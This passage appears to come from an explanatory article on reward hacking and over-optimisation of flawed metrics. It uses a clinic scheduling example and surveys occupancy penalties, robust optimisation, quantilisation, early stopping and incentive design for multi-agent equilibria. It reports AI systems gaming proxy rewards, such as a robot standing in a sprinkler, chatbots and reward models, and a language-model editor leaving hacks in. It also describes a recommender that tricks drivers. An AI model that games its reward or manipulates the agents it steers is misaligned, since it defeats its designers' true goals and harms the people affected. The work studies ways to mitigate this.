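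Biddulph and Carroll ran into the same problem when they had a language model edit hacks out of the instructions. In the word puzzles, hacking fell from 47% to 25% when the editor was told which behaviour to remove, but only to 43% when it was given just a general definition of exploiting a loophole. The editor left in, for example, orders not to include any criticism, because it had not been told that users had asked for it.

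An unwanted maximum is the hardest unintended outcome to detect. If the clinic program maximises total health but leaves a few patients with no appointments, a coordinator, 300 restarts and a perfect survey of everyone's health will not reveal a problem, because the program has met its objective. The health service can compare the schedule with those that maximise the minimum or the product of patients' health, and examine the differences. It can also show doctors and patients which appointments each patient would get. These steps make clear how the schedule distributes care, but people still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

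In the table, "yes" means a test is suited to revealing a cause, though the test can still miss it. "Sometimes" means the test is suited to revealing the cause only in some cases.

| Test | Search stops early | Bad equilibrium | Incomplete metric | People adapt | Unwanted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent changes alone | Sometimes | No | No | No | No |
| A group changes together | Sometimes | Yes, if the group is large enough | No | No | No |
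| Coordinator or central optimum | Sometimes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Restarts from varied points | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Counterparts that adapt | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Held-out welfare measures | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Anomaly detectors and monitors | No | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Loophole searches | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| People judge the outcome | No | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |

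## How can over-optimisation of a flawed metric be limited?

A health service that tests its clinic program thoroughly may still miss a flaw in the metric. It can reduce the damage from such flaws by limiting how far the program optimises its score. Most methods for doing this start from a reference policy, which is known, acceptable behaviour, such as the way staff booked appointments before they had the program.

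### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Designers usually pick a proxy because it rises and falls with the true objective in situations they know. *Correlated Proxies* defines a proxy as r-correlated if the proxy reward and the true reward, measured at each moment under the reference policy, have a positive correlation r. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy does.

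How much can go wrong depends on how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each situation taking each action, with later moments counting for less. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares two policies' occupancy measures by adding up, over every situation and action, the squared difference between the two shares divided by the reference policy's share. Because of this division, χ² is large when the new policy often does what the reference policy rarely does.

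Suppose 1% of the appointments that staff booked were five-minute visits. If the program raises this share to 2% and keeps the mix of other appointments the same, χ² is 0.01. If it raises the share to 50%, χ² is 24.3.

Let P and T be the average proxy and true rewards, and let σ_P and σ_T be their standard deviations under the reference policy. For any policy π that does nothing the reference policy never does,

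(T(π) − T(ref)) / σ_T ≥ (1/r) × [ (P(π) − P(ref)) / σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²) ].

The program should maximise the proxy minus a penalty of σ_P√(1 − r²) times the square root of χ². The coefficient on the square root is 0.6 standard deviations if r is 0.8, and 0.95 if r is 0.3. With r at 0.8, filling half the slots with five-minute visits incurs a penalty of 0.6 × 4.92, or 2.95 standard deviations. If this raises the proxy by 4 standard deviations, true reward must rise by at least 1.3 standard deviations, but true reward might fall if the proxy rises by only 2.

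The expression in square brackets is zero for the reference policy, so a program that finds the maximum gets at least zero. Such a program can't do worse than the reference policy if the designers have the right value of r.

Developers of language models already penalise departures from a reference model, but they usually compare the probabilities of each action in a given situation. Small changes in these probabilities can add up. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty accounts for this because it also compares the situations that each policy leads to.

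The researchers tested the penalties in simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, in a small garden where a robot waters tomatoes, and on a chatbot. The garden's proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered to it. For the chatbot, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. In the diabetes simulator, health is the true reward and cost is the proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version. The table shows true reward, where higher is better, and both penalties use χ².

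| | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | – |

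The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in every environment tested. It achieved 84% of the improvement possible from training on the true reward in the traffic environment and 86% in the diabetes environment, but only 11% in the pandemic environment. These results are best cases, because the weight on each penalty was chosen using the true reward.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

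Many different true rewards can have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under whichever of them is worst for it. If the policy raises the proxy by p standard deviations, its worst possible change in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

rp − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

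This bound is tighter than the earlier one. When half the visits last five minutes and the score rises by 4, it guarantees a gain of about 1.5 instead of 1.3.

The researchers compared the two methods in new runs. The worst-case columns show the change from the reference policy in standard deviations and exclude anything the reference policy never did.

| | True reward, reference | True reward, occupancy penalty | True reward, robust | Worst case, occupancy penalty | Worst case, robust |
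|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Diabetes | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The robust method improved the worst case in all five settings and the true reward in two. But every worst case was still below zero, the reference policy's score. A perfect optimiser would have reached at least zero, so training fell short of the theoretical guarantee.

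The results also depend heavily on r, the assumed correlation between the metric and the true reward. In the traffic test, the robust method earned −750 with r at 0.3, but −1,034 at 0.5 and −1,337 at 0.9, both worse than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r by measuring the true reward in a sample of cases. If a health service measured 100 independent cases and found a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.86. A cautious designer would use 0.72, which raises the penalty weight in the original method from 0.6 to 0.7.

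Designers who know more about the true reward can narrow the range of possible rewards. One version of the robust method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. When the worst case was calculated over only the proxy's features, the method guaranteed gains of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When it was calculated over the features of the real objective, including commuting time or political cost, the worst cases were −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee therefore failed in the situation where designers most need it, when the proxy omits part of the real objective.

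### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation limits optimisation without estimating a correlation. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser ranks the actions in a reference distribution by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. If q is 1%, any given action is at most 100 times as likely as under the reference distribution, so expected harm is at most 100 times as high.

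Suppose one in every 100,000 schedules that staff might write does 10,000 units of harm and the rest do none. The expected harm from a staff-written schedule is then 0.1 units, and a 1% quantiliser raises it to at most 10. A maximiser that ranks a harmful schedule first does 10,000 units of harm.

This bound holds only if large benefits that the proxy omits can't offset the harms it omits. Otherwise, ordinary schedules could look harmless on average because some do great good and others do great damage, and the top 1% might contain only the damaging ones. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, any departure from imitating the reference distribution can be arbitrarily bad.

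Carey also tested quantilisers that learned from human play in three games with flawed rewards. One game rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers beat the ordinary learners in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, at q = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only in one of those two, a pinball game.

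Repeated choices weaken the protection. If a 10% quantiliser chooses separately on each of five days, it can make a harmful five-day sequence 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as under the reference distribution. Choosing among whole five-day plans keeps the factor at 10, but this requires a reference distribution over those plans.

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. As N grows, the winner is more likely to be an answer that the reward model overrates. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a version that limits how much selection can raise any answer's probability, much as a quantiliser does. They prove that this version's performance doesn't decay as N grows if the reward model usually agrees with the true reward about which of two typical answers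 is better. They also prove that ordinary best-of-N does equally well if designers choose N correctly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of unusual answers, for which the reward model is least reliable.

Softer selection has helped only modestly with robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely without selection. Choosing among 75 candidate actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen, raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points at some settings. Most of that gain disappeared when selection was very soft.

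*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, doubts that limiting the amount of optimisation is worthwhile, because it restricts everything the agent does, good or bad. It also points out that the limit only works if harmful behaviour is harder to find than the intended behaviour. This may not be true of the clinic program, which could well find five-minute visits before it finds the shared physiotherapy site. The paper also considers training agents only on outcomes within a short period, which removes the incentive for long-term schemes but leaves the agent free to optimise fully within that period.

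### Stopping early

If a health service has a held-out measure of welfare, it can stop training when that measure begins to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a stopping rule for designers who don't have such a measure. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure, and each reward as the direction in which it rises fastest. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces.

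Training starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, both rise. When training reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction, so it slides along the face, which may lower the true reward. Each later face can turn training further from the proxy's direction. Optimising a proxy can therefore raise the true reward at first and lower it later, even though the proxy hasn't changed.

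Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most θ. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true reward's direction could be as large as φ + θ. The true reward is certain to rise only while this sum is below 90°. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum, which is the gain when training moves straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30°, training stops when the gain falls below half its maximum.

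In 30,400 tests in small artificial environments, optimisation first raised and then lowered the true reward 19.3% of the time. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. Stopping can leave the true reward lower than full optimisation would, because many proxies would have done no harm if fully optimised. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule where avoiding a fall is essential. The program stops sooner than necessary if the designers set θ too high, and the rule may give no protection if they set it too low.

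The rule, like the occupancy penalty, assumes that the true reward is a sum of rewards for individual actions in particular situations. Welfare often doesn't fit this assumption because it has diminishing returns. In the earlier clinic with ten staff hours, welfare is highest at five hours each of long consultations and short visits. But each hour moved from long consultations to short visits adds the same amount to the score, so the rule might never stop the program from moving more. To avoid this, the designers would have to include the day's totals in the description of each situation.

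### Optimising under several candidate objectives

Designers who can't settle on one welfare function may be able to list several plausible ones. Suppose the health service isn't sure whether quick access or long consultations matter more to its patients. The table shows how much each plan would change welfare under each view.

| Plan | If access matters more | If consultations matter more | Worst case | Average, 80% on access | Largest regret |
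|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep today's schedule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Add some short visits | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Switch to short visits only | 10 | −12 | −12 | 5.6 | 12 |

A planner that maximises the worst case keeps today's schedule, giving up a likely gain of 6 to avoid a possible loss of 1. A planner that maximises the weighted average switches entirely to short visits. It would add only some short visits if the probability that access matters more fell below about 73%. Averaging also requires a common scale for both welfare functions. If the numbers in the consultations column were ten times as large, this planner would also add only some short visits.

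Regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan under the same welfare function. Minimising the largest regret leads to the middle plan. Liu and colleagues suggest using regret when designers don't know r, but leave this to future work.

An agent can also treat its stated reward as evidence of what its designers intended. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name inverse reward design. The agent infers which true objectives would have made the stated reward a sensible choice in the situations the designers had in mind. If every visit lasted twenty minutes when the health service wrote its metric, counting visits and counting minutes of care would have ranked schedules identically, so the metric is equally good evidence for both objectives. A program that discovers that it can schedule five-minute visits should therefore remain unsure whether they are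 an improvement, and could ask a person, as Eckersley recommends when no option is clearly best.

Inverse reward design helps in situations that the designers never considered, but not in familiar ones that they misjudged. All these approaches also fail if every candidate omits the same thing. In Liu and colleagues' chatbot test, combining several reward models raised the true reward only from 15.97 to 16.12, perhaps because the models shared some errors.

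### When caution protects a bad status quo

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution of actions would come from. Records of past staff actions are an obvious source. If staff neglected some patients, a program that stays close to those records will probably neglect them too.

Checking what an agent learns can avoid the need for a reference policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an agent that tests any experience with a surprising reward. The agent trains one copy of itself with the experience and one without, scores both by its current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward.

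However, the agent must start with experience that contains no reward hacking. Random behaviour provided this for the robots, but for the grid worlds the researchers had to build versions with the loophole removed, which designers can do only if they know about the loophole.

A reference policy can also rule out real improvements. If staff never used a shared physiotherapy site, the bound in *Correlated Proxies* doesn't apply to any policy that opens one, however much patients would benefit. *Correlated Proxies* also constructs cases in which a policy does only things the reference policy sometimes does and raises both the proxy and true rewards, but the bound can't guarantee any gain. A program that maximised the bound could then keep the reference policy unchanged.

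The health service could move in stages, adopting each improved policy as the new reference, but it would have to check patients' welfare at every stage. Taking the top 10% of schedules, and then the top 10% of those, gives the same result as taking the top 1% at once. Without a check in between, the limit on expected harm therefore rises from 10 times the original level to 100 times.

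## How can a group of agents be moved to a better equilibrium?

Limiting how hard agents optimise doesn't help if the metric is right and the agents are stuck in a bad equilibrium. Whiff and Poof could measure welfare perfectly and still got 6 instead of 10. A designer who wants 10 can change what the agents earn, what they know, what they can commit to, or how they learn.

The right change depends on whether the better outcome is already an equilibrium. For Whiff and Poof it is, so the designer only has to move them to it once. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, because each player gains by defecting, so the designer has to change the game.

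### Paying agents for the difference they make

An agent's marginal contribution is the welfare of the group minus what welfare would be without that agent. A designer can use it as the agent's reward:

Uᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(a without i).

If agent i changes its action and the others don't, the second term stays the same, so the agent's reward changes by exactly as much as welfare does. Welfare is therefore a potential for the game, like the one Rosenthal found in congestion games, and the equilibria are the local optima of welfare.

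Recommendations can move selfish agents to a better equilibrium. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) studies the road network in Braess's paradox. Drivers can take an upper or a lower route, each with a wide road that always takes 1 hour and a narrow road that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it. A third route crosses between the two and uses both narrow roads. If half the drivers take the upper route and half take the lower, every trip takes 1.5 hours. But crossing would then take only 1 hour, so drivers switch until everyone crosses and every trip takes 2 hours.

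Now suppose each driver pays a toll equal to the delay they cause others, which is worth x hours on each narrow road. When half the drivers take each route, travel time plus toll is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 hours on the upper route and 1 + (0.5 + 0.5) = 2 hours for a driver who crosses. Nobody gains by crossing, so the best outcome is now an equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues note that such tolls can be unfair, because rich drivers hardly notice them.

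Rewarding agents for their marginal contributions doesn't remove every bad equilibrium. In a version of the earlier example of Ann and Ben, the villages are sites X and Y, each worth 1 when covered. Agent 1 can cover either site, while agent 2 can cover X or nothing. The table gives each agent's reward under two rules.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Welfare | Marginal contributions | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
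| X, idle | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| X, X | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Y, X | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Y, idle | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

When each agent's reward is its marginal contribution to welfare, it is an equilibrium for agent 1 to choose X and agent 2 to stay idle. This gives a welfare of 1, although the optimum is 2. Agent 1 gets a reward of 1 at either site, and agent 2 gets nothing by joining agent 1 at X. Rewarding both agents with the full welfare doesn't remove this equilibrium, and Chen and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy in games like this is 2 at every level of altruism.

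Rewarding each agent for its marginal contribution has a practical advantage over rewarding every agent with the full welfare. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that in a large data network, the full reward requires telling every router the throughput of the entire network at every step.

### Sharing the credit

Splitting the value of X equally between the agents who choose it solves the example. Agent 2 can then earn 0.5 by joining agent 1 at X, after which agent 1 does better by moving to Y. Equal sharing is a case of the Shapley value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the agents could arrive. The first agent to reach X contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each agent's average is 0.5.

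But equal shares can also make the best outcome unstable. If Y were worth only 0.4, agent 1 would receive 0.5 by sharing X and 0.4 by covering Y alone. Both agents would stay at X, for a welfare of 1 instead of 1.4. If agents were rewarded by their marginal contributions, agent 1 would move to Y, because it would receive nothing at X.

Martin Gairing found the rule with the best guarantee for the worst equilibrium. With many agents, an agent alone at a site worth 1 receives 1 under this rule, while two agents receive about 0.418 each and three receive about 0.254 each. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) gives formulas for both the worst and the best equilibrium. The table uses these formulas to show the share of the highest possible welfare that each rule guarantees in large groups.

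| Rule | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contributions | 50% | 100% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% |
| Gairing's rule | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Switching rule | 63.2% | 100% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues study rules under which an agent's reward depends only on the value of its site and the number of agents there, and never rises as more agents join. They prove that any such rule that guarantees more than 50% of the best possible welfare in the worst equilibrium will sometimes make the best outcome unstable.

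Their switching rule avoids the trade-off by giving agents a little more information. An agent normally earns its marginal contribution. It earns Gairing's shares instead if it can't reach the most valuable uncovered site but could displace an agent that can, either directly or through a chain of moves. In the example, agent 2 can't reach Y but can displace agent 1 from X, so it earns 0.418 for joining agent 1 there. Agent 1 can reach Y, so it still earns its marginal contribution. Because that is zero at a shared site, agent 1 moves to Y.

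Typical results can be much better than these guarantees. In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) generated 100,000 problems in which ten vehicles each choose between two of eleven targets and succeed 80% of the time. The worst equilibrium they found reached 71.5% of the best welfare with marginal contributions (the guarantee was 55.6%), 74.4% with equal shares (56.8%) and 80.2% with an optimised rule (68.8%).

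Dividing rewards works much less well when agents achieve more together than apart. Paccagnan and Marden show that equal shares then give the best possible guarantee, but if the value of a project grows with the square of the number of agents on it, that guarantee is 10% for ten agents. Paying agents their marginal contributions can also cost too much when the rewards are real money. In the example of the ten graduates, the reform is worth 200 and fails if anyone drops out, so each graduate's marginal contribution is 200 and the designer would owe 2,000.

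### Letting agents make mistakes

If a better equilibrium already exists, random mistakes can help agents find it. Garrido-Merchán's stag hunters followed a rule called log-linear learning, in which a higher β means fewer mistakes. In any game with a potential Φ, the long-run share of time that the agents spend at a combination of actions a is proportional to

e^(βΦ(a)).

The hunters had separate rewards, and their potential was highest when both hunted hare. If every agent instead earns the full welfare or its marginal contribution to it, welfare is the potential, and the same mistakes favour the best outcome.

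With a higher β, the agents spend more of their time at the best outcome in the long run, but they may take far longer to reach it. The table shows both effects for Whiff and Poof when they start from the equilibrium in which neither pushes.

| β | Long-run share of time both push | Average turns until both first push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.0% | 43 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 810 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 325,500 |

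The agents can leave the bad equilibrium only if one of them first pushes alone, which lowers welfare from 6 to 0. At β = 2, an agent makes this mistake about once in 163,000 turns, and half the time it corrects the mistake before the other agent joins in. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) proves that in some potential games, the time agents need to settle grows exponentially with β.

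Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, proved the first upper bound on the time agents take to reach a nearly efficient Nash equilibrium that covers potential games in general. The bound grows exponentially with the number of agents. They explain that this is unavoidable without further assumptions, because otherwise the agents could quickly solve problems that have no known fast method. If the agents are interchangeable, the bound grows much more slowly. Their results also allow for small errors in the rewards.

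Optimistic learning is another way to select a better equilibrium, but random rewards can mislead it, as they did in the noisy climbing game.

### Asking agents whether they are content

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) describes agents that find the best equilibrium while seeing only their own payoffs and exchanging very simple messages. In each learning phase, every agent picks an action at random and mostly sticks to it, but occasionally tries the others. An agent that finds a better action signals that it is discontent. Otherwise, the higher its payoff, the more likely it is to signal that it is content.

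The probabilities are chosen so that, at an equilibrium with welfare W, all the agents signal content together with probability

ξ^(C − W),

where C is a constant and ξ is between 0 and 1. With ξ = 0.35, one more unit of welfare makes unanimous contentment about 2.9 times as likely. Each agent counts which of its own actions most often coincided with unanimous contentment, and eventually commits to that action.

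Earlier versions needed every agent to hear every other agent. In this version, agents talk only to their neighbours, and links can fail, so each agent passes on a table of recent signals from the whole group. Kiremitci and Sayin tested this on a random game with seven agents, three actions each and three equilibria. They ran it 50 times for a million phases, with each link failing 10% of the time. Groups that shared tables covering five phases came close to the welfare of the best equilibrium, and did almost as well as groups with perfect communication. Groups with tables covering three phases learned more slowly and less consistently. The method worked whether welfare was measured as the sum or the product of payoffs.

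The best outcome in this game was not an equilibrium. The agents reached it only when the researchers told them to tolerate any action, however much they could gain by switching. The method therefore selects the best existing equilibrium when agents insist on their own interests, and can reach a better outcome only if they give up those interests.

This method may be hard to use with many more agents. The seven agents have 2,187 possible combinations of actions, so each comes up about 457 times in a million random phases. Twenty agents would have about 3.5 billion combinations. The method also requires agents to signal honestly, but an agent that prefers a different equilibrium could gain by pretending to be discontent.

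### Promises and contracts

A promise of payment can change behaviour even if the payment is never made. Suppose a designer promises 7 to whichever of Whiff and Poof pushes alone. Each then does better by pushing, whether the other pushes (10 instead of 0) or not (7 instead of 6). Both therefore push, and the designer pays nothing because neither pushed alone.

Agents that are still learning may collect such payments for a while. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies agents whose average regret shrinks over time, where regret is how much more an agent would have earned by playing its best single action every round. A designer with a fixed total budget can't always steer these agents, because they may learn so slowly that the budget runs out first. If total payments have no fixed limit, the designer can steer them to a chosen equilibrium in simple games, and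 the average payment per round shrinks towards zero.

Agents can also transfer rewards to each other. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets agents propose binding contracts for these transfers, and any agent can veto a contract. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a contract could make a defector give 2.5 to a cooperator. Each cell of the payoff table gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

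| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| First defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both prefer signing it to going without, which would give them 1 each. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe everything and write detailed enough contracts, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats maximises the sum of their rewards.

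However, the agent who proposes the contract can take the whole gain. In this example, the proposer could demand 2 for signing, leaving itself with 5 and the other player with 1. The sum rises from 2 to 6, but the minimum stays at 1. The product is 5, compared with 9 if they split the gain equally.

### Threats and delegation

If agents meet repeatedly, the threat of future punishment can replace a contract. Suppose two players each get 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. After each round, they play again with probability δ. If both cooperate until one defects and then defect forever, a player expects a total of 3/(1 − δ) from cooperating and 5 + δ/(1 − δ) from defecting. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if δ is at least ½. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, so the threat makes cooperation possible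 but doesn't guarantee it.

*Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* describes a program that searches for joint plans that such threats can support. It ranks plans by welfare and, starting from the top, checks whether the other agents could stop each agent from gaining by deviating. In one example, four cars approach a junction with conflicting goals about who crosses first. The plan that meets three cars' goals requires the black car to wait. But the black car can slip into a gap behind the blue one, and the others can't prevent this, so the program rejects the plan. It eventually selects one that meets only two cars' goals.

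A threat also has to be believable, which can be as hard for agents that care about welfare as it was for Buchanan's donor.

Another option is a mediator, a third party that acts for anyone who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player then never earns less by delegating than by defecting, and earns 3 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates.

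*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts, mediation, repeated play and reputation on six language models in four social dilemmas. The models consistently defected in the original games. Contracts and mediation were the most effective at getting them to cooperate. Repeated play also produced cooperation, but much less when partners changed. In simulated populations where the more successful models spread, these arrangements produced even more cooperation.

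### Shared signals and recommendations

A random signal can coordinate agents without payments. In a correlated equilibrium, each agent receives an instruction and has no reason to disobey it, given what it can infer from the instruction about the others. The lottery that sends seven computing jobs to server A and two to server B meets this condition. An agent sent to A succeeds 6 times in 7 but would succeed only 2 times in 3 if it switched to B, and an agent sent to B always succeeds. The distinct numbers in the agents' prompts served a similar purpose, although not every model used them.

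Signals can also do better than any Nash equilibrium. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. Each gets 6 if both wait and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. The best Nash equilibrium gives them about 9.3 in total. A signal that is equally likely to tell both to wait, only the first to go, or only the second to go gives them a total of 10 on average. A driver told to wait doesn't know what the other will do, and expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from going.

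Signals can't help fully rational drivers in Braess's network, because in traffic games with very many drivers the correlated equilibria match the Nash equilibria. Carissimo and colleagues therefore studied drivers that learn imperfectly. Each simulated driver keeps a table of estimates of how good each route is after each signal. A central recommender reads all the tables and chooses which signal to send each driver in each round.

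The simulations ran for 10,000 rounds with between 100 and 900 drivers and 3 to 93 possible signals. With 93 signals, the drivers came very close to the best average time of 1.5 hours. With three, they did about as well as drivers without a recommender, who already did better than the 2-hour equilibrium. Random signals gave the worst results. More signals helped because each driver had more rows in its table, so the recommender could more often find a row that favoured the intended route. The recommender had to keep varying the signals, since a driver who always sees the same one learns as if there were none.

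The recommender does not select or create an equilibrium, because when half the drivers go each way, any of them could still save half an hour by crossing. The method works by "tricking" drivers, in the paper's word, into thinking that crossing is worse than it is. It assumes the recommender knows every driver's table, which Carissimo and colleagues call unrealistic. They also warn that a recommender could use the same technique to pursue other goals.

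### Who holds the power, and what if the metric is wrong?

All these methods require someone with the power to change the agents' situation. A team lead who decides for everyone needs even more power, but can move several agents at once.

| Method | Power it requires | What can happen if the metric is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution rewards and tolls | Setting every agent's reward | Every agent earns more by exploiting the same omission |
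| Noisy learning | Setting the learning rule | The group spends most of its time at the wrong maximum |
| Signals of contentment | Setting the learning rule and messages | The group ignores harm that no agent's payoff includes |
| Promised payments | Observing actions and paying for them | The designer pays agents to leave a better outcome |
| Contracts | Enforcing transfers between agents | The parties gain at the expense of outsiders |
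| Punishment and mediation | Observing and responding to deviations | Agents who refuse to follow a harmful plan suffer for it |
| Recommendations | Predicting how agents respond to signals | Agents move towards a harmful outcome without knowing why |

An equilibrium with a low score can protect people from a flawed metric. Suppose covering site Y in the earlier example disturbs the neighbours so much that its true value is −2, while the metric still counts it as 1. Equal shares would move the agents from the equilibrium that scores 1 to the one that scores 2, and true welfare would fall from 1 to −1. With marginal contributions and log-linear learning at β = 5, the agents would spend 98% of their time at the harmful outcome.

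Contracts can harm outsiders even if they are based on a perfect measure of the parties' own rewards. Two firms that would both profit from high prices face a prisoner's dilemma, since each can gain by undercutting the other. A binding contract to keep prices high would solve the firms' dilemma but make their customers pay more.
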